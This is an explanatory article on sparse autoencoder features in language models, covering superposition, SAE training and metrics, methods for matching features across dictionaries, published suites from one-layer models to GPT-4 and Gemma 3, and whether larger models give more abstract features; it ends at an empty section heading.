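# Sparse autoencoder features compared across model sizes

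## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and how can two be compared?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. For each piece of text, it rewrites that activity as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. The list is called the SAE's dictionary, and its entries are called features. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse engineer trained networks. Since 2023, researchers have applied it to language models ranging from a one-layer toy model to commercial systems such as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. They can therefore ask whether large models contain the same features as small ones, but both "large" and "the same" have more than one meaning here.

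### Neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, called an activation vector. The most important one here is the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its own output vector to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Layers also contain blocks of neurons called MLPs, whose activations form another vector that an SAE can take as input.

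Interpreting such a vector one neuron at a time, by collecting the text on which each neuron fires and naming the pattern, mostly fails for language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to unrelated kinds of text like this are called "polysemantic". A search for a neuron devoted to Arabic script found only one with any Arabic among its top twenty examples, and only one of those twenty contained it. The model still represented Arabic script, along a direction that drew on at least 27 neurons.

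The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones it can hold grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, so reading along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping concept that is present.

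Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed when a network will overlap features despite the interference this causes. They trained a tiny network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90 percent it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Overlap causes little interference when features are rare, because they are seldom present at the same time.

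*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a smaller case, in which three concepts are represented by three directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. If one concept is active with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative numbers to zero then recovers all three concepts' strengths exactly, even though the plane has only two dimensions. But if all three concepts are equally active, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this case from one in which no concept is active.

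Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so they are weaker evidence for it than people often suppose. Shi and colleagues point out that if two concepts lie on perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both concepts even though the directions don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which training favors a polysemantic neuron. A single on-off neuron is used to predict the next token in four mutually exclusive contexts, each with its own correct token. If the neuron fires for one context only, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.69. For large trained models, superposition therefore remains a hypothesis, and it is the starting point for SAEs.

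### The encoder, the decoder and sparsity

Call the language model under study the subject model. Let x be one of its activation vectors, with n entries, and let M be the number of features in the dictionary, usually much larger than n. The SAE has two halves. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder rebuilds the vector:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

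Here σ is an activation function, the b terms are learned offsets, and d_i is the i-th column of the decoder matrix. Each feature has an activation f_i(x), a number that varies from token to token, and a direction d_i, which stays fixed after training. Two features can be compared by either their activations or their directions.

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a charge for using many features at once:

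$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

Without a sparsity penalty, an autoencoder with more features than input dimensions could simply copy its input, and its features would be meaningless. Stronger algorithms for sparse decomposition exist, but Bricken and colleagues deliberately avoided them because they might recover features that the subject model's own simple layers cannot access.

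SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Early SAEs use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and an L1 penalty on the sum of all activations. The penalty pushes weak activations to zero but also shrinks strong ones. Suppose a concept is present with strength 10 and the penalty's weight λ is 2. Training then minimizes (10 − f)² + 2f, which gives f = 9, one unit too low. TopK keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used it for their work on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, pair it with a penalty on the number of active features instead of their total strength. In the example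 above, f then stays at 10 as long as using the feature reduces the error by more than the penalty. The count provides no gradient for adjusting the thresholds, so they train with an approximate gradient in a narrow window around each threshold.

These losses reward accurate reconstruction from few active features, without reference to concepts. People or other language models name the features later by inspecting the text on which each one fires. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore distinguish a feature, which is a number, from a concept, which is a quality that a text may or may not have. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, go further and call the learned units "latents", reserving "feature" for whatever the subject model represents. The caution is sensible because the experimenter chooses M. If M is too small, concepts must share features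 or go missing; if it is larger, one feature may be replaced by several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting.

### Four measurements

L0 is the average number of features active on one token. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three dictionaries of between one million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and L0 was below 300 in all three. With TopK, the experimenter sets L0 directly. Reconstruction gets easier as L0 rises, so a reconstruction error is hard to interpret without the L0 at which it was measured.

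The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the SAE's average squared reconstruction error divided by the average squared error from always predicting the mean activation. Take four tokens with activations (4, 0), (0, 4), (4, 4) and (0, 0). Their mean is (2, 2), and each lies at squared distance 8 from it. Suppose the SAE returns (3, 0), (0, 3), (4, 3) and (0, 1). Each reconstruction is off by 1 in one coordinate, so the average squared error is 1 and the FVU is 1/8, or 0.125. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVU of 0, predicting the mean gives 1, and an SAE that does worse than the mean scores above 1. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65 percent of the variance, so their FVU was at most 0.35.

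FVU treats every part of the activation alike, whether or not the subject model uses it. Downstream loss tests more directly whether the reconstruction preserves what the model uses. The experimenter replaces the real activation with the reconstruction, lets the model finish running, and records its loss in predicting the next token, usually as an increase over the unmodified model's loss. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly comparable FVU at different sites in Gemma 2, Google's family of open models, but the loss rose more when they replaced the residual stream than when they replaced the output of a single sublayer. They suggest, plausibly, that this is because everything the later layers receive passes through the stream, while one sublayer contributes only a small part of it.

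Finally, some features are dead, meaning they do not activate over a long sample, usually ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues counted about 2 percent dead features in their dictionary of one million, 35 percent at four million and 65 percent at 34 million, so the largest dictionary had about 12 million live features. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead features with two changes to training. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and they added a loss term that trains dead features on whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. Without these changes, up to 90 percent of features were dead. With them, 7 percent were dead in a dictionary of 16 million.

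### Two kinds of size

Model size is the number of parameters in the subject model. Width is the number of features in the dictionary, written M in the formulas. They are independent, since researchers can train a narrow dictionary on a huge model or a very wide one on a toy model. Many statements about how SAEs behave "at scale" conflate the two.

The three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries differ in width but share one subject model, so comparing them can't show the effect of model size. Gemma Scope is more useful for that purpose because it covers the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 at matching widths, from 16,384 features to about a million. For the 27-billion-parameter version, its only width is 131,072 features. Gao and colleagues also vary the number of features and the size of the subject model separately.

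Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, show how easily dictionary width and model size can be confused. They conclude that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". One of their experiments isolates the effect of width by widening the dictionary while keeping the same subject model, the small Pythia 160M. But their largest subject model, Llama 3 8B, also had a wider dictionary than the basic Pythia one, with 131,000 features against 32,768, so a difference between those two could come from the size of the model or the dictionary.

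An experimenter comparing sparse autoencoders across model sizes can hold constant either the number of features in the dictionary or the number of features per dimension, known as the expansion factor. A dictionary of 32,768 features has 64 features per dimension for Pythia 70M, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions, but about 43 for Pythia 160M, whose residual stream has 768. Keeping the expansion factor constant gives the larger model a wider dictionary. Either choice can affect the comparison, so a result that holds under both deserves more trust.

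### Matching by direction

Suppose two researchers train SAEs on the same layer of the same model, using different random seeds. The order of features is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one SAE need not correspond to feature 12 in the other. To find counterparts, the researchers can compare the features' decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

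Here is a case small enough to check by hand. Dictionary A contains a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.8, 0.6). Dictionary B contains b₁ = (0.96, 0.28) and b₂ = (0, 1). All four vectors have length 1, so each cosine is just a dot product:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.96 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.94 | 0.60 |

If we match each feature in A to its nearest neighbor in B, a₁ and a₂ both match b₁, with cosines of 0.96 and 0.94. If each feature must have its own partner, pairing a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ gives the highest total cosine, but the second pair's cosine is only 0.60. With a cutoff of 0.7, the nearest-neighbor rule counts two shared features and the one-to-one rule counts one.

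Paulo and Belrose prefer to pair features one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best overall assignment. They count a feature as shared only if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. Switching to nearest neighbors barely changed the count on their dictionaries. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best cosine, the fraction of features whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and the stricter count that also requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree. Published sharing rates can be compared only if they use the same rule.

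In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.04 in absolute value, so a cutoff of 0.7 is far above chance for any given pair. The same cutoff, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees, would be lenient in a plane.

This method works only for features from the same subject model. A direction in Pythia 70M is a list of 512 numbers and a direction in Pythia 160M is a list of 768, so their dot product is undefined. Padding the shorter list with zeros makes the calculation possible, but the result is meaningless. Suppose a two-dimensional model represents French text along (1, 0) and a three-dimensional model represents it along (0, 0, 1). The padded vector is (1, 0, 0), so the cosine is 0 even though both directions represent French text. Swapping the first and third coordinates throughout the larger model, in the residual stream and in every matrix that reads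 from it or writes to it, changes the cosine to 1 without changing the model's outputs.

The same objection applies to two models of equal dimension that started from different random seeds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, doesn't change a model's behavior. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates do have some special significance in practice, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. But that gives no reason for coordinate 17 in one model to correspond to coordinate 17 in another.

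### Matching by activation

Text is something two models can share. Run both on the same passage, write down how strongly each feature fires on each token, and compute the Pearson correlation between the two columns of numbers. The dimensions of the models never enter the calculation. Imagine a feature for cities in model A and two candidate partners in model B:

| | a | flight | from | Paris | to | Rome |
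|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| B: cities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| B: Italy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

A's city feature has a correlation of 0.99 with B's city feature and 0.38 with the Italy feature. B's numbers are higher, but correlation does not depend on overall scale.

Bricken and colleagues used this method on two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed. They recorded activations on 40,960,000 tokens and searched the second model's dictionary for the feature most correlated with the first model's Arabic-script feature. The best match had a correlation of 0.91 and also responded to Arabic script. The sample has to be that large because interesting features fire rarely. Arabic made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens, so a sample of this size would contain roughly 53,000 Arabic tokens. A feature that fires once in ten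 million tokens would fire about four times, too few for a reliable match, and very wide dictionaries contain many rare features.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares only models that split text into the same tokens, because otherwise the columns do not line up. The search always returns a best partner, even for a feature with no real counterpart, so researchers have to choose a cutoff or a filter, and that choice affects the result.

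Correlation between activations measures whether two features fire on the same inputs, but not whether they have the same effect on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues therefore also compared how the two Arabic features shift the model's predictions. These effects were less similar than the activations, though both features raised the probability of Arabic characters.

Where both methods apply, their scores are not interchangeable. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) computed both for retrained ReLU dictionaries on CLIP, an image model, and the same matched pairs averaged 0.525 by decoder cosine and 0.417 by correlation. Neither score measures whether deleting one feature changes the output in the same way as deleting its partner. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes testing this and reporting the result alongside the cosine. On the image model DINOv2, a larger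 share of matched pairs passed the test at layer 11 than at layer 6.

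## Which dictionaries have been trained, from one-layer models to GPT-4?

Training a sparse autoencoder on a large model takes a lot of compute, so most evidence about the effect of model size comes from a few published dictionaries and from suites that laboratories have released. The people who trained them rarely intended them to be compared with one another, and their different aims led to different choices of layer, width and data. Anthropic wanted to test the method on a toy model and then on a commercial one. OpenAI wanted a method for training very wide dictionaries. Google and a group led from Fudan University wanted to provide dictionaries so that other researchers would not have to train their own.

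### The one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model because it probably has fewer features to find, and because features in its only MLP layer affect the output almost linearly, which makes their effects easy to calculate. They trained the transformer on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, then ran it on 40 million passages and kept the activations of its 512 neurons at 250 tokens from each. They shuffled these activation vectors so that each training batch would mix many passages, and trained the dictionaries on just over 8 billion of them without repeating any. The narrowest dictionary had 512 features, one per neuron, and the widest had 131,072, or 256 per neuron. Most of their detailed analysis is of a dictionary with 4,096 features.

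Some features stopped firing during training, and the team revived them with a procedure called resampling. At four points, they looked for features that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps (about 100 million vectors) and pointed each one at an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. In the finished dictionary of 4,096 features, 168 (4 percent) still never fired in a sample of 100 million tokens. Another 292 fired less than once in a million tokens. The researchers could make sense of almost none of these 292, and suspect they are an artifact of training.

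The same team worried that training an autoencoder on a larger model might cost more than training the model itself. With 100 features per neuron, an autoencoder for an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Templeton and colleagues reduced the compute needed by training on the residual stream instead of the MLP layer, which has more dimensions. They used the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. In theory, the stream also lets a dictionary capture a whole feature when several layers each write part of it, because the stream contains the sum of their outputs. A dictionary trained on one layer's output would capture only a fragment of that feature.

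The compute needed for a training run grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount of compute, doubling the features halves the steps. The team trained many smaller autoencoders to find which split between features and steps gave the lowest training loss for each amount of compute, with the sparsity penalty held fixed. They fitted power laws to these results and used the fit to choose the number of steps for the 34-million-feature run. They describe this loss as a useful but imperfect proxy for interpretable features. The team trained the autoencoders on the fine-tuned version of the model that Anthropic was offering to customers at the time, while most of the other dictionaries come from base models, which have learned only to predict text.

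Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 dictionaries on the residual stream five sixths of the way through the network. They reasoned that a layer near the end should contain many features without yet being specialized for predicting the next token. They also trained dictionaries on GPT-2 small and on a series of smaller models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. The largest GPT-4 dictionary has 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens, in passages of only 64 tokens each.

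That dictionary had not converged even after training on 40 billion tokens. In the team's other GPT-4 runs, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as the width to the power 0.65. At that rate, a dictionary with 16 million features needs about six times as many tokens as one with a million, and the team did not have the computing power to train it that long. They also acknowledge that contexts of 64 tokens may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behavior.

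Neither company has disclosed its model's parameter count. Both models are almost certainly far larger than the one-layer transformer, but outsiders can't plot them on an axis of model size. Outsiders can browse features from both models, but they can't get the activations needed to run either dictionary on new text.

### Suites for open models

The first Gemma Scope suite has no such restriction, since Google released both the Gemma 2 models and the dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting versions of the same dictionary at different sparsity levels. They saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk and used more than a fifth as much computing power as training GPT-3 took.

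They covered three sites in each layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. The only widths that cover every layer and site are 16,384 and 65,536 features for the 2B model, and 16,384 and 131,072 for the 9B. The other widths for these two models cover only the residual stream, at one to three depths. The 27B model has one width, which covers only the residual stream at three depths.

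This coverage allows one small comparison across three model sizes. Dictionaries of 131,072 features exist at the exact midpoint of all three models (layer 12 of 26, layer 20 of 42 and layer 22 of 46, counting from zero), and each was trained on 8 billion tokens. The comparison would require versions with similar L0, because the team controlled L0 only indirectly, through the weight of the sparsity penalty.

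*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) covers every layer of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It includes 256 dictionaries, one for each combination of 32 layers, four positions per layer and two widths. The two widths are 8 and 32 features for each of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. At one of the four positions the dictionaries are transcoders, which predict the MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing their own input, so only 192 of the 256 are strictly autoencoders.

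He and colleagues trained with TopK, but started with 4,096 active features per token and reduced the number to 50 over the first tenth of training. They had found that with a fixed k, some features did not fire until halfway through training. After training, they replaced the TopK rule with a threshold, so that 50 features fire on average and the number can vary from token to token. They added no special loss to revive dead features, because dead features were rarely a problem.

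*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's second suite of dictionaries, which covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The suite includes dictionaries for every layer of every size, and a matching set for the chat version of each. The team made the chat dictionaries by training the base-model ones further on the chat models' own replies to users' prompts.

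### The suites side by side

"Undisclosed" marks what a company has withheld, and a dash means that no figure is given.

| Suite | Subject model | Layer and site | Activation function | Widths | L0 | Training tokens | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer, 512 neurons | MLP activations | ReLU | 512 to 131,072 | Varies by run | 8 billion | 4% (width 4,096) |
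| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, size undisclosed | Middle layer, residual stream | ReLU | About 1, 4 and 34 million | Under 300 | — | About 2%, 35% and 65% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, size undisclosed | Five sixths through, residual stream | TopK | Up to 16 million | Fixed at k | 40 billion (width 16 million) | 7% (width 16 million) |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Every layer, three sites | JumpReLU | 16,384 to about 1 million | Several per width | 4, 8 or 16 billion, rising with width | — |
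| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B | Three layers, residual stream | JumpReLU | 131,072 | Several | 8 billion | — |
| He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer, three sites plus transcoders | TopK, then a threshold | 32,768 and 131,072 | 50 | — | — |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Every layer, three sites | JumpReLU | 16,384 to about 1 million | Targets from 10 to 150 | — | — |

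### What else changes along with model size

The dictionaries trained on the one-layer transformer, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 differ in almost every respect, not just model size. The one-layer dictionaries decompose neuron activations computed by a single MLP layer. The Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries decompose the residual stream, which is the running total of what earlier layers have added. If a feature appears in Claude 3 Sonnet but not in the one-layer model, the cause could be this difference rather than model size.

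The layer a dictionary is trained on also affects the results, regardless of model size. Gao and colleagues trained the same kind of dictionary (32,768 features, k of 32) at different layers of GPT-2 small. Features from earlier layers were easier to explain as simple patterns of tokens. Dictionaries from later layers were better at recovering concepts the researchers had chosen in advance, such as sentiment or the language of a text. Reconstruction error also rose through most of the network. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries come from halfway through the model and the GPT-4 dictionaries from five sixths of the way through, so they would probably differ somewhat even if the two models were identical.

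The way an autoencoder enforces sparsity affects how many features are active at once (L0). He and colleagues compared TopK with the older ReLU with an L1 penalty on Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the other settings the same. TopK lowered L0 from about 150 to 50, with equal or better reconstruction. Since the autoencoder alone can cause a threefold difference in L0, the higher L0 of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries is not evidence that a larger model has more concepts active at once.

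The expansion factor, or number of features per activation dimension, also varies. For a dictionary of 131,072 features, it is 256 on the one-layer transformer's neurons, but 57 on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, 37 on Gemma 2 9B and 32 on Llama 3.1 8B. The factor is unknown for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 because their developers haven't disclosed the dimension of the residual stream.

### Data, scaling and scoring

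An autoencoder can learn only from the text its makers run through the subject model. Bricken and colleagues used the Pile, and expected some of their features to be peculiar to it. Zhengfu He and colleagues used SlimPajama, another public collection. Lieberum and colleagues ran Gemma 2 on mostly English text, similar to the training data of its predecessor, Gemma 1. When they tested the dictionaries on different parts of the Pile, the results were worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection, and they suspect the English training text was the reason. If such a dictionary has few multilingual features, the cause could as easily be its training data as the subject model.

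The amount of training data per feature varies widely, from about two million activation vectors for the one-layer dictionary of 4,096 features to roughly 2,500 for the largest GPT-4 dictionary. In Gemma Scope, training length partly depends on width. The narrowest dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens, the widest on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. At any one width, the dictionaries for the 2B and 9B models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the suite is better suited to comparing models than widths.

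Short passages make a dictionary look better than it would on long documents, because the first few tokens of a passage are easy to reconstruct. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error in Gemma 2 9B started close to zero and rose quickly. The first ten tokens make up 16 percent of a 64-token passage, the length used for GPT-4, but only 1 percent of the 1,024-token passages that Lieberum and colleagues used for testing.

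Researchers also rescale activations before training. Most of these teams multiply all the vectors from a given site by one constant, which preserves their relative lengths. Gao and colleagues instead subtract the average of each vector's entries from that vector and then rescale it to length 1. Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs two vectors, of lengths 1 and 10, each with an error of a tenth of its length. The squared errors are 0.01 and 1, so the longer vector counts a hundred times as much under a single constant, while both count equally under the second method. Such gaps in length are common at the start of a passage. At most layers of GPT-2 small, the first token's vector is more than ten times as long as the others. The Gemma Scope and Llama Scope teams leave out the special token that opens a text.

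Papers don't always calculate these scores the same way. He and colleagues report explained variance, but they divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation, without first subtracting the mean. In the earlier four-token example, the FVU was 0.125, so the usual calculation gives an explained variance of 0.875. The average squared length there is twice the average squared distance from the mean, so their formula gives 0.94 for the same reconstructions.

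The number of features counted as dead depends on how many tokens are checked. The figures for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 both use ten million tokens, so they are comparable in that respect. He et al. checked for silent features over only 100,000 tokens, and their guideline during training was that about 10 percent was satisfactory. A working feature that fires on average once in a million tokens has a 90 percent chance of staying silent for 100,000 tokens, but almost no chance of staying silent for ten million. Their 10 percent therefore can't be compared with GPT-4's 7 percent.

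### Gemma Scope 2 as a controlled comparison

Most of these differences are absent from Gemma Scope 2. One team trained dictionaries on five sizes of the same model family, using the same sites, widths, activation function, learning rate, batch size and rescaling rule. The team covered four layers in each model most thoroughly, about 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of the way through. These are layers 5, 9, 12 and 15 in the 270M model and layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the 27B model. At each of these depths, the team trained residual stream dictionaries with about 16,000, 65,000, 262,000 and one million features, using L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150.

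The targets are an important improvement on the first suite. There the penalty was λ for each active feature, so fewer was always cheaper, and the same λ could lead to different values of L0 in different models. McDougall and colleagues replaced it with a penalty on the distance from a chosen number of active features, L*:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\,\bigl(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 - L^*\bigr)^2$$

Here ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of active features. With a target of 50, the penalty is zero for 50 active features and 4λ for either 40 or 60. Training therefore pulls L0 toward the same value whatever the size of the subject model, but the resulting L0 values still match only approximately. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* labels the dictionaries small (an L0 of 10 to 20), medium (30 to 60) and big (90 to 150), without giving exact values. Two dictionaries with the same label could differ in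 L0 by almost a factor of two, so a careful comparison would measure the L0 of each one.

The team also changed training in two ways. A penalty on features that fire often removed every feature active on more than 10 percent of tokens. A "Matryoshka" loss trains the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself, and does the same for larger and larger parts up to the whole. This helps keep general features from losing some of their cases to more specific ones. The team trained all five Gemma 3 sizes this way, so the changes don't disturb comparisons within Gemma 3, but they complicate comparisons with Gemma 2 dictionaries, where both the subject model and the training method differ.

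For one combination of width and L0, the suite also includes dictionaries trained from other random seeds. These show how much dictionaries from the same model differ, a baseline that most comparisons lack. Only a larger difference between models can count as an effect of size.

Dictionaries of the same width have different expansion factors in models of different sizes. The residual stream has 640 dimensions in the 270M model and 5,376 in the 27B model, so a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 26 features per dimension in the 270M model and 3 in the 27B model. The available widths also allow a comparison at nearly equal expansion factors. The 1B model, with 1,152 dimensions, has 57 features per dimension at a width of 65,536, and the 27B model has 49 at a width of 262,144.

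The subject models also differ in how much training they received, which no choice of dictionary can change. Google trained the 1B model on 2 trillion tokens and the 27B model on 14 trillion, so a feature found only in the larger model could result from the additional training rather than its size.

Most of the comparison this design makes possible has yet to be done. But McDougall and colleagues did measure how often residual-stream features fire across model sizes and depths, using about 51 million tokens. Most features fire rarely. None fires on more than a tenth of tokens, but that result reflects the penalty on frequent features, so it is little evidence about Gemma 3 itself.

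The suite's makers say they show the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy in the middle of each model, but the published curves cover only the 1B model. There, wider dictionaries and higher L0 improved reconstruction without much effect on how well a language model could explain the features. The interpretability scores by layer also come only from the 1B model. Researchers who want either result by model size will have to compute it from the released weights. The makers may not offer much help, since Google DeepMind's interpretability team has made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

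## Do larger models yield more abstract features?

Published features from large models are more abstract than those from the one-layer transformer. They respond to a concept across many words, languages or formats, while the one-layer features mostly track particular tokens and kinds of string. This doesn't show that features become steadily more abstract as models grow, because the published examples come from dictionaries that differ in many ways besides model size, and the few comparisons that hold the method fixed measure abstraction only indirectly.

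### The one-layer model

For close study, Bricken and colleagues chose features whose subject a simple program could recognize. These subjects included Arabic script, which has its own ranges of character codes; DNA sequences, which appear as long strings of A, T, C and G; and base64, a way of writing binary data as text that looks like a random run of letters, digits and two symbols. For each subject, the program scored text by how much more likely it was under that subject's description than in the training data as a whole, and the team compared the scores with the feature's activations. The correlation was 0.74 for Arabic script, 0.8 for DNA and 0.38 for base64. The team attributes the low base64 correlation mainly to the program, which also accepted hexadecimal strings, although the dictionary has a separate feature for those.

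These correlations show when a feature fires. To find out what the Arabic feature does, the team set it to zero, and the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. They also held the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10, and the generated text fit their interpretation of the feature.

Many other features respond to a token in a particular context. One fires on "the" in mathematical writing and makes words such as "denominator" more likely. One of the wider dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", in different contexts. A few features are broader, such as those for Australia and Canada, which predict the names of places there. But the team found nothing clearly like the emotion neurons earlier researchers had reported in models trained on both text and images.

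Hand-picked cases can't show what a typical feature is like, so one of the researchers scored the interpretability of a larger sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. They also had Claude write an explanation of each feature and neuron, then use it to guess which tokens that feature or neuron makes more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent by chance.

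### Claude 3 Sonnet and other large models

The best-known feature from Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, this feature had the highest average activation in the dictionary each time. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the team trained the dictionary only on text.

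Another feature responds to errors in code. It fires on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid inputs to a function, so it does not only detect typos. When the team gave the model correct code and set the feature to three times its maximum activation, the model produced an error message. When they gave it faulty code and set the feature to minus five times the maximum, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug.

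A third feature fires on the names of functions that perform addition, even when the addition is indirect. For example, it fires on "bar" if "bar" only calls "foo" and "foo" adds two numbers, but not if "bar" calls a function that multiplies. The team then increased this feature's activation while asking the model for the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

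OpenAI's published examples from GPT-4 include features for phrases about human flaws, rising prices and rhetorical questions. Features that cross languages also appear in much smaller models. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) lists the tokens that features of Gemma 2 9B promote most strongly. One feature promotes words for "your" in English, Thai, Lithuanian and Korean, and another promotes words related to cold, such as "freezer" and "chilled". Liu and Deng deleted such features one at a time in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared each deletion with deleting another feature active at the same position. Deleting the tested feature changed the score of its top token more in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer and model.

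Templeton and colleagues measured the specificity of four Claude 3 Sonnet features by having Claude 3 Opus rate how well text fit each feature's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean fit). Opus rated about 1,000 activations per feature, and the text with the strongest activations consistently fit the description. The researchers had chosen these four features because they were easy to describe, but they also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and the features were significantly more interpretable on average.

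None of these scores measures abstraction. A feature that fires only on the word "file" would score very well because it can be described with perfect accuracy.

### Depth, site and selection

Much of the contrast between the one-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet comes from their difference in depth. A one-layer transformer moves information between tokens once, with its attention heads, and then processes it once, in its MLP. To recognize "bar" as an addition function, a model has to connect "bar" to "foo" and "foo" to addition, which seems to need several steps in sequence. The feature's absence from a one-layer model is therefore unsurprising, and is poor evidence about how two models with dozens of layers differ.

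Features also depend on which part of the model the autoencoder is trained on, even within one model, as the GPT-2 small dictionaries show. In the one-layer model, the MLP is the last step before the output, so every feature there directly raises the probability of some next tokens, whereas the Claude 3 Sonnet features come from the middle of a much deeper model.

The two teams also selected their examples in opposite ways. Bricken and colleagues wanted features that a program could check from the characters alone, which rules out almost anything abstract. Templeton and colleagues searched programming text for features that would demonstrate depth of understanding. These choices would have made Claude 3 Sonnet's features look more abstract even if the two dictionaries had contained the same mix of simple and abstract features.

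### Comparisons within one family

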